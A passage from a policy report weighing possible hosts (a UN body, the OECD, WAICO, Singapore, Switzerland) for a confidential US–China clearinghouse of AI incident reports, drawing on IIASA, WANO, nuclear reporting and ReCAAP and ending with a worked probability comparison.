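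The evidence on the other side is stronger. The scientific panel can't regulate anything and its co-chairs would not even recommend a policy, but the United States still called it overreach and voted against its members. The January list also includes several narrow services that regulate nobody:

- The Asian anti-piracy agreement known as ReCAAP runs a centre in Singapore that shares reports of attacks on ships.
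- The UN Register of Conventional Arms collects voluntary reports from governments on weapons they buy and sell.
- The International Lead and Zinc Study Group publishes market statistics.

ReCAAP is the most discouraging example, because its centre does for shipping roughly what the clearinghouse would do for AI, and its modest technical mandate did not keep the United States from leaving. Trump's order gives no separate reason for the withdrawal, which may have had more to do with saving money than with principle.

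The ITU's good standing in Washington also depends on staying within its existing work. *United States to fight ITU move to become internet regulator* (Convergencia Latina, 2026) reported that Arielle Roth, the American official in charge of telecommunications policy, backed Bogdan-Martin's re-election but said the United States would fight any attempt to turn the ITU into an internet regulator. In a submission about the agenda for an ITU policy forum, the US government objected to discussing space debris, saying it was outside the organization's core mandate. If Washington considers even debris among communications satellites to be outside the ITU's mandate, it is unlikely to accept that runaway AI agents fall within it.

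Helberg's remarks also give the argument little support. He was describing talks with allies, and he said the administration had not yet decided what to do. Nextgov also quotes a complaint in the administration's AI Action Plan that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards. A UN office in which Chinese engineers had equal access to American failure reports would be a much bigger step than coordinating with Britain or Japan on deepfakes.

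Washington seems to distinguish between international bodies, perhaps based more on whether it expects to influence them than on whether they regulate. An American runs the ITU, and the Treasury controls the domestic clearinghouse. This is an inference from a few cases, and the administration has not announced such a rule. If the inference is right, promising Washington that a UN clearinghouse would be purely technical won't be enough to win its support, because the clearinghouse would be useful to China only if Washington did not control it.

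Most of this would change if Washington and Beijing jointly asked the UN to host the clearinghouse. The other members would struggle to refuse, and the files would have strong legal protection in both countries. But Trump's term runs until January 2029, and it would be unwise to delay the clearinghouse until a president wants to make that request.

In the meantime, UN bodies could help without holding any reports. A clearinghouse based elsewhere could publish a yearly summary with no company names, which the scientific panel could cite as existing research. Engineers could compare safety tests at ITU meetings. At the ITU's July summit in Geneva, the Chinese research institute CAICT launched an initiative to pool methods and resources for evaluating AI models, and a workshop covered benchmarks. American companies are already involved with the ITU, and executives from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft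 and Amazon sit on a commission that the ITU helped launch that month.

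## The OECD or the World AI Cooperation Organization as host

The OECD and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) are both smaller than the UN and already work on AI. Of the two, the United States belongs only to the OECD and China only to WAICO, which it founded. If either organization hosted the clearinghouse, one country's laboratories would have to send reports to a body in which their government has no vote. Neither is known to have offered to host it.

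### The OECD's reporting work

The OECD adopted its principles for trustworthy AI in 2019, and 50 countries now adhere to them. It has a common framework for reporting AI incidents. Developers also report under a code of conduct from the Hiroshima process, an effort by the G7 group of rich democracies to guide companies that build advanced AI.

Twenty-five organizations in nine countries had filed reports under the code by February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), an account of a panel in New Delhi. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, told the panel that coordinated transparency and incident reporting were the most important safety infrastructure to build. The next step would be to share more information about failures and near misses, which could eventually lead to an international AI incident response centre.

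The OECD collects reports on how companies follow a code of conduct, which is closer to the clearinghouse's purpose than anything WAICO has announced. However, filing such a report is much less risky for a company than describing how its agent escaped. The 25 filings show that companies will report on their general practices, but they are weak evidence that the same companies would trust the OECD with reports of their failures. The total also does not show whether any of the companies is Chinese. A laboratory in Hangzhou might reasonably hesitate to report under a code written by a group that excludes its government.

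Even the G7's leaders have given the scheme little attention. Tanner and colleagues report that the reporting framework was updated in May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers. The leaders discussed incident sharing when they met in June, but their published texts did not mention the Hiroshima process. At an expert discussion in July, speakers described efforts to get more people to use the OECD's incident taxonomy, which sorts incidents into types, so presumably many organizations that could use it don't yet.

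American membership in the OECD doesn't guarantee American support. Cormann told the New Delhi panel that "occasionally we should slow down" to test and audit AI systems. At the same summit, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, complained about forums that spread fear of AI. If the OECD started collecting reports of American companies' failures, the White House might object to the OECD much as it does to the UN.

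### An archive in France

The OECD is based in Paris, so a clearinghouse inside it could rely on the immunities the organization already has in France instead of negotiating its own. This could save years, as the delays for private bodies in Switzerland suggest. But the laboratories' lawyers would first have to check three things in the OECD's legal agreements:

- whether they bar orders to produce documents as well as searches
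- whether they cover encryption keys and files on rented servers
- whether they contain a security exception like the one in the Global Fund's Swiss agreement.

France's membership of the EU causes two further problems. Deposits would need an exemption from the AI Act's reporting rules, and France can't grant one by itself. France could also promise to keep its own police out of the archive, but that promise might not bind the European Commission.

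The other problem is that France has to apply EU sanctions. It couldn't give the clearinghouse the exemption suggested for Switzerland unless the EU agreed, and Chinese depositors would know this before they filed anything.

The OECD would also have to let the clearinghouse hire Chinese engineers on the same terms as Americans, with the same immunity and access to the files. If China could send only visitors or liaison officers, the clearinghouse would fail the test of staff entry, even if they got French visas easily.

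### How China built its own organization

China proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, presented it as a response to calls from the Global South (roughly, developing countries) to narrow the digital divide. Xi promoted the proposal at the 2025 APEC summit, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026.

The founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, the news outlet Yicai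 reported.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua, and the foreign ministry said China was the first country to do so. Russia's government has since accepted it, the news agency Tatar-inform reported. The date the agreement takes effect is less clear. The Russian business site Klerk.ru gives 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree and may have confused the two.

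Some Western experts don't take the organization very seriously. Participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarized called it "more of an optics exercise" and said it had few African participants. The second criticism looks wrong, since ten of the 29 founders were African. Nine more signatories and a Chinese ratification suggest that WAICO is more than symbolic. Still, *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project on standards in China, described WAICO's leadership and governance as unsettled after the first signings. In November the Chinese foreign ministry was still talking about getting the organization running.

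A supporter could see being new as an advantage for the World AI Cooperation Organization. Its members may still be able to write rules for confidential reports before its procedures are settled, whereas the OECD would have to fit a clearinghouse into its existing procedures.

### What WAICO's agreement says

The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and has its headquarters in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its aims are to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" and to promote international cooperation and "global governance on artificial intelligence", which is almost word for word what Kratsios said the United States totally rejects.

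Safety is therefore part of WAICO's purpose, but its members seem to have work in mind other than receiving companies' confidential accounts of failures. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional body for communications authorities that includes Russia, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. The Chinese foreign ministry said in November that WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South.

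The Chinese ministry's summary of the agreement doesn't mention confidentiality or immunity, but the agreement may still cover them, since a press release can easily leave out legal clauses. Russia's foreign ministry has published the agreement, according to Klerk.ru, so a laboratory's lawyers should check the text for the protection of archives, the immunity of staff and the power to waive either. They would also need to see the headquarters agreement with China, which would normally set deadlines for visas and limits on police entry.

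Even well-drafted clauses would be untested. A laboratory deciding whether to file would have no past case to look to in which Chinese security officials wanted a WAICO file and accepted a refusal.

### An American report in Shanghai

Suppose the San Francisco laboratory sends its seven-field report, which omits the names and the attack steps, to a WAICO office in Shanghai. American export law would treat any controlled technology in the report as an export to China as soon as it arrived. If the report went to the OECD in Paris instead, the question of an export to China would arise only when a Chinese engineer opened the file. This difference matters less than it seems, because the clearinghouse exists to show such reports to Chinese engineers, and the laboratory has to assume that Chinese officials will read them anyway.

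The follow-up correspondence is a bigger worry. If an engineer in Hangzhou asks whether the agent had internet access by design, the answer could help identify the laboratory. With WAICO as host, that exchange would go through Shanghai, under Chinese laws that require organizations to cooperate with state-security bodies, rather than through a third country such as Singapore or Switzerland. A treaty could exempt WAICO from those laws, but the American laboratory would have to trust Chinese courts and security services to respect the exemption.

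American law would give the archive little protection. WAICO wouldn't qualify under the International Organizations Immunities Act unless Congress made an exception, so an American court could treat any WAICO records within its reach like those of an ordinary foreign organization.

WAICO's membership would add to the political problems of using it as host. Russia, Iran and Cuba have all signed, and no American laboratory would want to explain to Congress why it sent safety reports to an organization that answers to those governments. Rules could keep member governments from seeing the files, but the laboratory would still have to publicly defend sending them.

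American engineers would also have to work in Shanghai. They would risk breaking American export law by sharing information with their colleagues, and Chinese secrecy law by taking information home. Immunity might cover their official work, but some would probably decline the posting.

### A Chinese report in Paris

An OECD archive would pose similar but somewhat milder problems for a Hangzhou laboratory. The archive would be in France rather than the United States, and an American prosecutor who wanted the file would have to overcome the OECD's immunity. But France is an American ally, and the United States is among the governments that set the OECD's budget and rules, while China is not. If those governments decided to use reports to find out which Chinese companies had restricted chips, Beijing would have no vote to block them.

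Filing in Shanghai would at most let the Hangzhou laboratory postpone getting any required export approval until its report was due to go to San Francisco. Officials might treat an international organization in Shanghai as a foreign recipient, in which case the laboratory could need approval before filing there.

| | OECD | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Government without a vote | China | United States |
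| Location of the archive | France, a third country bound by EU law | China, one of the two rivals |
| Most relevant work | Incident framework and developers' reports | Technical standards |
| Where the files would need a separate legal promise | China | United States |

The two hosts are therefore not equally bad. The OECD is one-sided in its membership, but WAICO is one-sided in its location as well.

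### Could associate status fix this?

The simplest remedy would be to give whichever country is not a member a status short of membership, such as observer or associate. Its officials could then attend meetings, read papers and perhaps help design the reporting form.

Associate status wouldn't let China veto the OECD's rules for the files or let the United States veto WAICO's. An organization might also suspend an associate more easily than a member, and would be most tempted to do so during the kind of political break the archive has to survive. China also has little reason to accept a junior position in a mostly Western organization when it has just founded its own.

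The United States is even less likely to become an associate of WAICO. Its administration was reportedly preparing to exclude countries from Pax Silica for joining the Chinese framework, so it could hardly join that framework itself, even as an associate. The two groups are not yet mutually exclusive, since Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. But an energy-rich state that trades widely can belong to both more easily than either superpower can join the other's group.

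Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, compares the wider US–China race in AI to American rivalry with the Soviet Union. If both governments see the OECD and the World AI Cooperation Organization as part of that contest, each will see associate status as a concession to the other.

### A separately governed unit

A more promising idea is a unit that uses the parent organization's legal status but has its own board, with equal numbers of American and Chinese members. The OECD has some experience of housing bodies with a separate identity. It provides the secretariat for the Global Partnership on AI, and its Nuclear Energy Agency helps run a system for sharing reports of reactor faults.

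The board would need control over four decisions that a parent organization normally makes: who reads the files, who gets hired, when staff lose their immunity, and whether the rules can change. The OECD's member governments would have to promise not to overrule the board on any of these, and agree to let the depositors decide what happened to the files if the governments closed the unit.

They might agree to all this if the United States asked them to. But the Chinese government would still need to promise that its courts and agencies would respect the unit's archive, and it would probably want that promise in an agreement it was party to. By then, the two countries would have negotiated most of what an independent clearinghouse in Singapore or Switzerland would need. Using the OECD as host would spare them only the agreement with the host state and some office administration, and the clearinghouse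 would still carry the OECD's name.

Under WAICO, an equal board would achieve even less, because it couldn't move the server out of China. The members could put the unit in another country, but they would then need a second host agreement and lose the main convenience of using WAICO.

The OECD could hold American reports and WAICO Chinese ones, with each forwarding warnings to the other. This would spare both governments the embarrassment of joining a rival's organization, but it would leave Chinese laboratories' reports in China, where the regulators the laboratories fear could most easily reach them. It would also turn each safety report into a message between two political blocs.

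### Using their formats

A shared reporting format avoids most of these difficulties because the clearinghouse can copy a form or list of categories without joining the organization that wrote it. It would also help engineers find similar cases. If an American laboratory files an agent's escape as a "security breach" and a Chinese one files the same thing as a "loss of control", a search for one term will miss the other report.

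The two countries may be closer on this than their diplomacy suggests. Participants in the July discussion said that Chinese AI law contains the three risk categories used in the international AI safety reports (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk). These categories are too broad for diagnosing a fault, but they are a neutral starting point, since neither the OECD nor WAICO owns them. The participants also warned that different reporting methods could make incidents hard to compare across jurisdictions, and said New York and California had coordinated their definitions for that reason.

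The clearinghouse should start with the OECD's incident framework, as Karson and Koh suggested for the government channel, and adapt it to the seven-field report. It would be sensible to publish the resulting form in Chinese and English under the clearinghouse's own name, because Chinese officials may find it easier to approve without the OECD's logo.

WAICO has no known format for incident reports, but it may write one, since harmonizing standards is one of its functions. The July participants thought the two countries might split over standards for AI agents. If WAICO does write a format, the clearinghouse could publish a table showing which OECD and WAICO categories correspond. A laboratory could then use the format its regulators prefer, and engineers in the other country would still understand its reports.

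### Giving either one the files

However, the clearinghouse can't correct a bad choice of archive with a conversion table, because a laboratory that has filed a report depends on the host's promises about custody for as long as the file exists.

WAICO is unsuitable for now. An archive in Shanghai would not be acceptable to both capitals, and American depositors probably wouldn't consider it safe from compelled disclosure. Stronger secrecy clauses wouldn't change the location or Washington's view of the organization. A Chinese laboratory might also prefer an archive that its own security services couldn't easily reach.

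The OECD would be a possible fallback if Singapore and Switzerland both refused, but only for reports without names or attack details. Beijing would first have to accept the OECD publicly, and the OECD would have to hand control of the files to a board with equal US and Chinese representation. Getting Beijing's acceptance would be harder, because the Chinese government would be asking its companies to report their failures to an organization in which China has no vote.

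## How earlier shared bodies fared

American and Chinese AI laboratories have never shared a body like the clearinghouse, so its founders would have to learn from cases where other rivals exchanged information or staff. Four examples are worth studying: a research institute that brought together East and West during the Cold War, an association of nuclear power companies, a government system for reporting reactor faults, and a centre in Singapore that collects reports of piracy.

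Each of the four bodies has been through at least one serious quarrel between its members, so they show how particular arrangements held up in a dispute. Four hand-picked cases can't show how often such bodies succeed, especially since all four are still running and bodies that collapsed early get less attention. None of the four has had to protect a company's technical secrets from a direct competitor.

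### An East–West institute near Vienna

President Lyndon Johnson backed an East–West research centre in 1966 as one of several ways to improve relations with the Soviet bloc. Twelve scientific organizations founded the centre in 1972 as the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), in Laxenburg, just outside Vienna. Systems analysis means using mathematical models to study large problems, such as a country's energy supply.

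Before the institute went to Vienna, negotiators meeting in Moscow in 1969 privately agreed on a British site, an American director and a Soviet chairman, according to McDonald (1998), *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide*. (McDonald worked at the institute and relied mostly on American documents.) Britain then lost the institute because of an unrelated spy scandal. It expelled about a hundred Soviet diplomats, and its relations with the Soviet Union froze, according to a 1992 talk by Raiffa, the Harvard professor who became the institute's first director.

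That left France and Austria. American academics had ranked Vienna very low when the organizers asked where they would be willing to work. The Soviet negotiators liked Vienna because it was neutral and cheap and had few strikes.

The founders of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis chose Laxenburg, in Austria, over a site in France in a divided vote. Austria's legal and financial terms settled the choice, rather than its neutrality. France could match Austria's tax and customs privileges only through a treaty between governments, and neither the United States nor West Germany would sign one alongside East Germany. Austria could grant the privileges without a treaty, and its subsidies made Laxenburg much cheaper. The clearinghouse could face a similar choice, because Swiss law has a category for bodies without a treaty and Singapore's apparently doesn't.

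IIASA protected itself from spies mainly by having no secrets. It did no confidential research, and Raiffa, its director, kept no confidential files and never locked his office. Its charter also let the director choose staff, which made it harder for a government to plant someone. In practice, the Soviet side at first insisted on sending lists of candidates for Raiffa to choose from, a compromise that took about six months to reach. The clearinghouse could copy the hiring rule, but it would have confidential material to protect.

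The founders also spent years designing a voting system that gave each bloc an effective veto. Raiffa knew of only one real vote the council ever took, which was on the site.

A much smaller safeguard, the requirement that Raiffa's Soviet deputy countersign his cheques, caused more trouble. The deputy was often in Moscow, so a $50 payment could take three weeks. Raiffa got around this with a $300,000 fund from the Ford Foundation, which he spent first and accounted for afterwards. The two-key encryption suggested for the clearinghouse's archive could cause similar delays, so it should cover stored reports but not the office's routine correspondence or bills.

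### Washington stops paying

In 1981 a British magazine accused Arkady Belozerov, a Soviet official at IIASA, of involvement in spying on North Sea oil exploration. He denied it but resigned at once and went home. By then the Reagan administration had replaced Johnson's policy of building bridges with one of isolating the Soviet Union.

That October the head of the National Science Foundation, which paid the American dues, told the secretary of state that the foundation would stop paying after 1982. The foundation's *U.S. Withdrawal from IIASA* (1981) cites "budget stringencies and other priorities", but it also refers to a classified memorandum, written three weeks earlier, on leaving the institute. Money was probably not the whole reason. In March 1982 the president's science adviser complained of "Soviet abuse of the Institute" and added that staying would be inappropriate while Poland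 was under martial law.

Whether the Soviet Union misused IIASA is still disputed. McDonald found that some people thought the classified record fully justified the American decision, while others called it an embarrassment to American intelligence.

American membership of the institute survived because the formal member was the National Academy of Sciences, not the government. When the academy withdrew, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private body in Massachusetts, took its place from January 1983. It raised $1.15 million that year, 57 per cent of what it owed. Britain's Royal Society also left. The Soviet Union nearly left in 1982, but the institute's Soviet chairman organized a lobbying campaign that eventually won over Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB.

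McDonald thinks IIASA would have been much less likely to survive with only American and Soviet members. The clearinghouse could be similarly fragile, since its laboratories would come from just two countries.

Private membership also did not free the Americans from review by their own government. From 1986 the White House wanted to review every National Science Foundation grant for IIASA, according to the State Department's *NSC Review of NSF Grant to the International Institute* (1986). The American Academy had applied for $500,000 in October 1985, and the National Security Council rejected the application in March 1987. Later reviews took 14 or 15 months each. A laboratory with a warning about an escaped AI agent can't wait that long.

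The United States restored its support for IIASA at the end of 1989, as communist governments in Eastern Europe were falling. By then IIASA had changed its international computer connections, and two security experts from AT&T Bell Laboratories had inspected the site. These precautions probably mattered less than the end of the Cold War, but they gave officials a defensible reason to change their minds.

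The institute has since kept other rivals as members. The Russian and Ukrainian academies both belonged in 2022, after Russia's invasion, according to IIASA. The National Academy of Sciences is again the American member, according to the National Academies' *U.S. Committee for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA)*. China decided to raise its contribution from 2026, IIASA (2026) reported.

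### Nuclear operators who report to each other

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is a closer comparison, because its members run power plants and tell each other about their failures. They founded it in May 1989, three years after the Chernobyl accident, because they had realized that an accident at one plant would affect all the others. According to a WANO presentation, every operator of a commercial nuclear plant belongs, and the association had 118 members at the time.

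Much of the exchange takes place through peer reviews, in which engineers from other companies visit a plant, watch how people work and tell the managers what they think is wrong. They also take home any good practices they see. The first international team went to Paks in Hungary in 1992, according to WANO's timeline. Members can also use a shared library of reports on past events.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is a private association, so its confidentiality depends on its members' promises rather than on diplomatic immunity. Ingemar Engkvist, its former chief executive, said in World Nuclear News' *In Quotes* that this confidentiality keeps plants willing to discuss "their own weakness". They are presumably also more willing because WANO doesn't regulate anyone or campaign for nuclear power.

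The record of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is good evidence that companies in rival countries can exchange embarrassing information through a private body, but weaker evidence that AI laboratories would. A nuclear power station in Hungary doesn't compete for customers with one in the US state of Georgia, and the cause of a stuck valve is worth little to another operator except as a warning. A competitor could learn much more from a report of an AI agent's escape. WANO's secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check how much its members admit.

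### What several centres add

WANO has several regional centres, so it never had to find one city that suited everyone. Its head office is in London, its regional centres are in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, and it has an office in Shanghai. In 1989, Soviet operators could deal with colleagues in Moscow and American operators with colleagues in Atlanta, while both belonged to the same association.

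The arrangement has survived the war in Ukraine, at least formally. WANO's published list of senior managers includes the director of the Moscow centre alongside those of Atlanta and Paris. The list must postdate the invasion, because it names a chief executive who took office in January 2023, according to WANO's *London Office*. It can't show whether Russian and Western engineers still speak as frankly as before.

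Regional centres also make it harder to keep standards uniform. Each of WANO's centres answers to its own board for the quality of its work and to the London office for carrying out common policies. WANO strengthened the London office's role in 2013, two years after the Fukushima accident, which suggests that members had found the office too weak. New centres also take time to set up. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear operators face a bright future* reported that the pandemic had delayed the Shanghai office, which was to become a fifth regional centre once the members voted for it, and WANO still describes it as an office.

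Branches of the clearinghouse in California and Zhejiang could help engineers write reports in their own language and explain to them what a foreign laboratory's questions meant. Branches would also make it easier for people to meet, and might preserve working relationships if one government stopped its citizens from travelling to the host state. But any report stored in a branch would be less safe, because it would come under the law of one of the two rivals.

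### Reactor reports between governments

Nuclear regulators have an exchange now called the International Reporting System for Operating Experience. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), near Paris, started it around 1980 for its mostly Western members. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, opened it to other countries in 1983, and the two agencies now run it together. The United States and China take part. Both agencies already had a seat and immunities, so they did not need to choose a new seat or negotiate new immunities for the exchange.

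When something instructive goes wrong at a reactor, the country's national coordinator, usually an official at the nuclear regulator, files a report on what happened, why, how serious it was and what others can learn. Only the coordinators and people they approve can read the full reports, and the agencies publish a summary every few years. The agencies' immunities protect their own copies, but not copies that officials download.

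The system has collected several thousand reports. From 2009 to 2011, when the world had about 440 reactors, it received roughly 80 a year, or one for every five or six reactors.

Some countries with large nuclear programmes report far fewer events than others, and the two agencies have long asked for more reports. Countries are supposed to report only events that others can learn from, so a low number doesn't prove concealment. But reporting is voluntary, and an official who files a report gets extra work and perhaps some embarrassment, while the benefit goes to reactor operators in other countries.

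Restricting access to incident reports doesn't remove an operator's reason to withhold information, because regulators write the reports and are often the people the operator most fears. They can pass on only what the operator has told them. The same would be true of an AI incident channel run by the CAC or the State Department. Nuclear operators founded WANO even though regulators already had an exchange, which gives some support for a separate exchange between AI laboratories. But Chernobyl was the immediate reason they founded it, and we can't know whether the regulators' exchange would have been enough.

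Having two parent agencies helped the system in 2022. The NEA suspended Russia over the invasion of Ukraine, but Russia still had access to the system through its IAEA membership. The suspension also strengthens the earlier doubts about the OECD as a host for the clearinghouse. Its member governments were willing to cut off a country's access to nuclear safety work to punish it for a war, and China would have reason to expect the same over Taiwan.

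### Piracy reports in Singapore

Governments concluded ReCAAP, the Asian anti-piracy treaty, in 2004. Its Information Sharing Centre opened in 2006 in Singapore, beside one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. Other governments in the region had also been interested in hosting it. Indonesia and Malaysia, which border the same shipping lane, did not join the treaty when the centre opened. Analysts often cite the choice of Singapore as one reason, along with worries about sovereignty.

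Coast guards and port authorities send the centre reports of attacks on ships. Staff check and classify the reports, warn other ships and publish statistics. Under the treaty, the centre should have the privileges and immunities it needs in the host state, which Singapore can grant under its immunities statute. Members must respect the confidentiality of what the centre sends them.

These protections have probably never had a hard test, because most of the reports are about petty theft, and a shipping company loses little when competitors learn about that. The straits had 108 incidents in 2025, the most in 19 years, according to The Straits Times' *Seaborne robbery cases in the Straits of Malacca and Singapore*. The intruders took nothing in almost half of the cases and stole engine spares in 31 per cent.

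China is a member of ReCAAP, NDTV reported, and the United States joined in 2014, so the two spent more than eleven years in the same information-sharing body in Singapore. ReCAAP is the only one of the four bodies discussed here on the list of withdrawals Trump ordered in January 2026, published in the Federal Register.

According to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Withdraws From 66 UN Organizations, Including ReCAAP and UNCTAD* (2026), a White House statement about the withdrawals objected to "globalist agendas" and to bodies that address important issues "inefficiently or ineffectively". The second complaint seems more likely to apply to ReCAAP's centre, which records thefts of engine parts. The order does not mention any action by Singapore or object to sharing a body with China.

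The centre continued to operate, and its director, Vijay Chafekar, told reporters that the United States had paid only a nominal sum each year and that its exit would not affect operations. Governors from 19 member states attended the centre's anniversary in March (ReCAAP ISC, *ReCAAP 20th Anniversary Celebrations and Symposium*, 2026). In July the centre reported 35 incidents for the first half of the year, down from 96 a year earlier (Mujibah, *Armed robberies against ships in Asia plunges 64% in first half*, 2026).

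Losing one side would harm the clearinghouse more than losing one member harmed ReCAAP. The member that left ReCAAP was one of 21, and its coasts are thousands of miles from the thefts. If American laboratories left the clearinghouse, the office could stay open and keep its archive safe, but the Chinese laboratories would have no American counterparts to exchange reports with.

### When the seat was to blame

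Some of these troubles came from where the body was, and others would have followed it anywhere.

| Trouble | Main cause | Would another seat have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| IIASA lost its British site | Britain's quarrel with the Soviet Union | Yes, and another seat did |
| Indonesia and Malaysia stayed out of ReCAAP | Partly the choice of Singapore | Perhaps, but a different neighbour might then have stayed out |
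| Washington stopped funding IIASA | A new American policy towards the Soviet Union | Probably not, because Soviet staff would have aroused suspicion in any city |
| Regulators file too few reactor reports | Weak reasons to report | No |
| The NEA suspended Russia | Its members' response to the war | Only if the host had different members, as the IAEA did |
| Washington ordered its exit from ReCAAP | A general review of international bodies | Probably not |

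The seat mattered most at the beginning, when governments were deciding whether to join. The American withdrawals came later, from decisions in Washington that a better-chosen city would hardly have changed. Six episodes are too few for a firm rule, and officials don't always give their real reasons. The United States might also have been slower to leave IIASA if its offices had been in Paris, where more American scientists wanted to work.

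If the pattern holds, a neutral location will help persuade the US and Chinese governments to accept the clearinghouse but won't do much to keep them in it. IIASA kept its American members because they belonged through a private academy and because other countries continued to fund it. The clearinghouse could do the same by making the laboratories its members and raising money from several countries.

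When the Reagan administration stopped funding IIASA in 1982, it promised not to oppose the private effort to keep the United States in. An AI laboratory would need the same tolerance to file reports with the clearinghouse, because the Commerce Department could send a single letter ordering it to stop.

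## Comparing the hosts and dividing the work

A host must first pass three tests: the US and Chinese governments must both accept it, it must be able to resist compelled disclosure, and it must admit staff of both nationalities. No candidate has passed all three, since nobody has publicly asked either government to approve a host, but the tests already rule out some candidates.

WAICO is unacceptable to Washington, and so is a UN body while the Trump administration treats UN work on AI as overreach. UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing of the WAICO agreement in July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). His attendance is unlikely to have reassured American officials who distrust both organizations. The OECD is unacceptable to Beijing unless the Chinese government publicly says otherwise.

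That leaves Singapore and Switzerland. Neither Washington nor Beijing has rejected them, and American and Chinese engineers could probably enter both, if Beijing let its own engineers leave. Each host country would still have to grant immunity before the clearinghouse could accept reports that name a laboratory.

Acceptance is also hard to get because several agencies in each capital could block the clearinghouse. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names nine American offices that could contribute to AI safety talks and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation or diplomacy with China on AI risk. It describes a similar problem in Beijing, where the candidates include the CAC, the foreign ministry and the security ministries. AsiaOne reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent had voiced differences with the Commerce Department over chip restrictions,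 though he later played them down. His approval would therefore be worth much less without a licence or a written exemption from Commerce.

### The candidates side by side

No published study appears to rank these hosts. The ratings below are judgments based on laws, votes and official statements, and a well-informed official in Washington or Beijing might disagree with several of them.

| Host | Whose law applies | Standing in Washington | Standing in Beijing | Protection of files |
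|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Singaporean law, with no EU rules to work around | Fair: it joined Pax Silica, but American officials worry about chip smuggling | Fair: China invited it to join WAICO, but may resent its pledges to protect American technology | Weak for an ordinary company, because police can demand files; strong if a special law grants full immunity |
| Switzerland | Swiss law, including any EU sanctions the government copies | Fair: American officials know it as a venue, but its 2027 summit may look like global regulation | Fair: it didn't copy EU sanctions over the Uyghurs, but did copy those on Russia | Limited at first, because blocking statutes mainly stop foreign investigators; strong with immunity, which some private bodies can get |
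| UN body in Geneva | The UN's own rules, which both countries have promised to respect | Poor: the United States voted against the UN's AI panel | Good: China has supported a UN role for years | Strong against courts because of the 1946 convention; weaker against the General Assembly, which can change the rules |
| OECD | French and EU law, limited by the OECD's immunities | Fair: the United States is a member, but the White House may dislike the OECD's safety work | Poor: China has no vote | Uncertain: the immunities may not cover encryption keys, and China has made no promise to respect the archive |
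| WAICO | Chinese law, limited by any immunities in its agreement | Poor: it promotes global governance of AI | Good: China founded it | Weak for American depositors, because no past case shows Chinese security officials accepting a refusal |

### Why an average misleads

Averaging the table's ratings for Washington and Beijing can hide a refusal by one of them. If good counts as 3, fair as 2 and poor as 1, Singapore and Switzerland average 2, but so do the UN body and WAICO, which Washington would almost certainly refuse. Enthusiasm in Beijing can't make up for that refusal, because American laboratories still couldn't file reports.

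In an invented example, Host A has a 0.6 chance of approval in each capital, while Host B has a 0.9 chance in one and a 0.2 chance in the other. If the capitals decide independently, multiplying these chances gives a 0.36 chance of both approvals for A and 0.18 for B, so A is twice as likely to open. Averaging them instead gives 0.60 and 0.55, which makes the hosts look about equally good.

In practice, the two governments' decisions would not be independent. One might refuse because the other had agreed, or a dispute might lead both to reject any host. November's chip rule caused such a dispute, with China's commerce ministry threatening countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Depending on how the decisions are linked, the chance of both approvals is between 0.2 and 0.6 for A and between 0.1 and 0.2 for B, so A is always at least as likely as B to get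 both.

A could still be the worse choice if its files are less safe. Suppose the chance that a court or agency forces a disclosure is 2 per cent a year at A and zero at B. The chance that A goes five years without a forced disclosure is 0.98 to the fifth power, or about 90.4 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 9.6 per cent.

Let V be the benefit of running the service for five years and C the harm from a disclosure. If that harm can arise only while the service runs, the expected value is 0.36 × (V − 0.096C) for A and 0.18 × V for B. The two are equal when C is about 5.2 times V. Above that, B is the better choice even though it is half as likely to open.

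The threshold moves a lot when the inputs change. These are also illustrations, not estimates:

| Change to the example | Chance that A opens | Chance that B opens | Chance of disclosure at A | B overtakes A when a disclosure costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.18 | 9.6% | 5.2 × V |
| Yearly risk at A is 1% | 0.36 | 0.18 | 4.9% | 10.2 × V |
| Yearly risk at A is 5% | 0.36 | 0.18 | 22.6% | 2.2 × V |
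| B's reluctant capital is at 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 9.6% | 2.6 × V |
| B's reluctant capital is at 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 9.6% | 7.8 × V |
| A's files stay at risk for ten years, for the same benefit | 0.36 | 0.18 | 18.3% | 2.7 × V |

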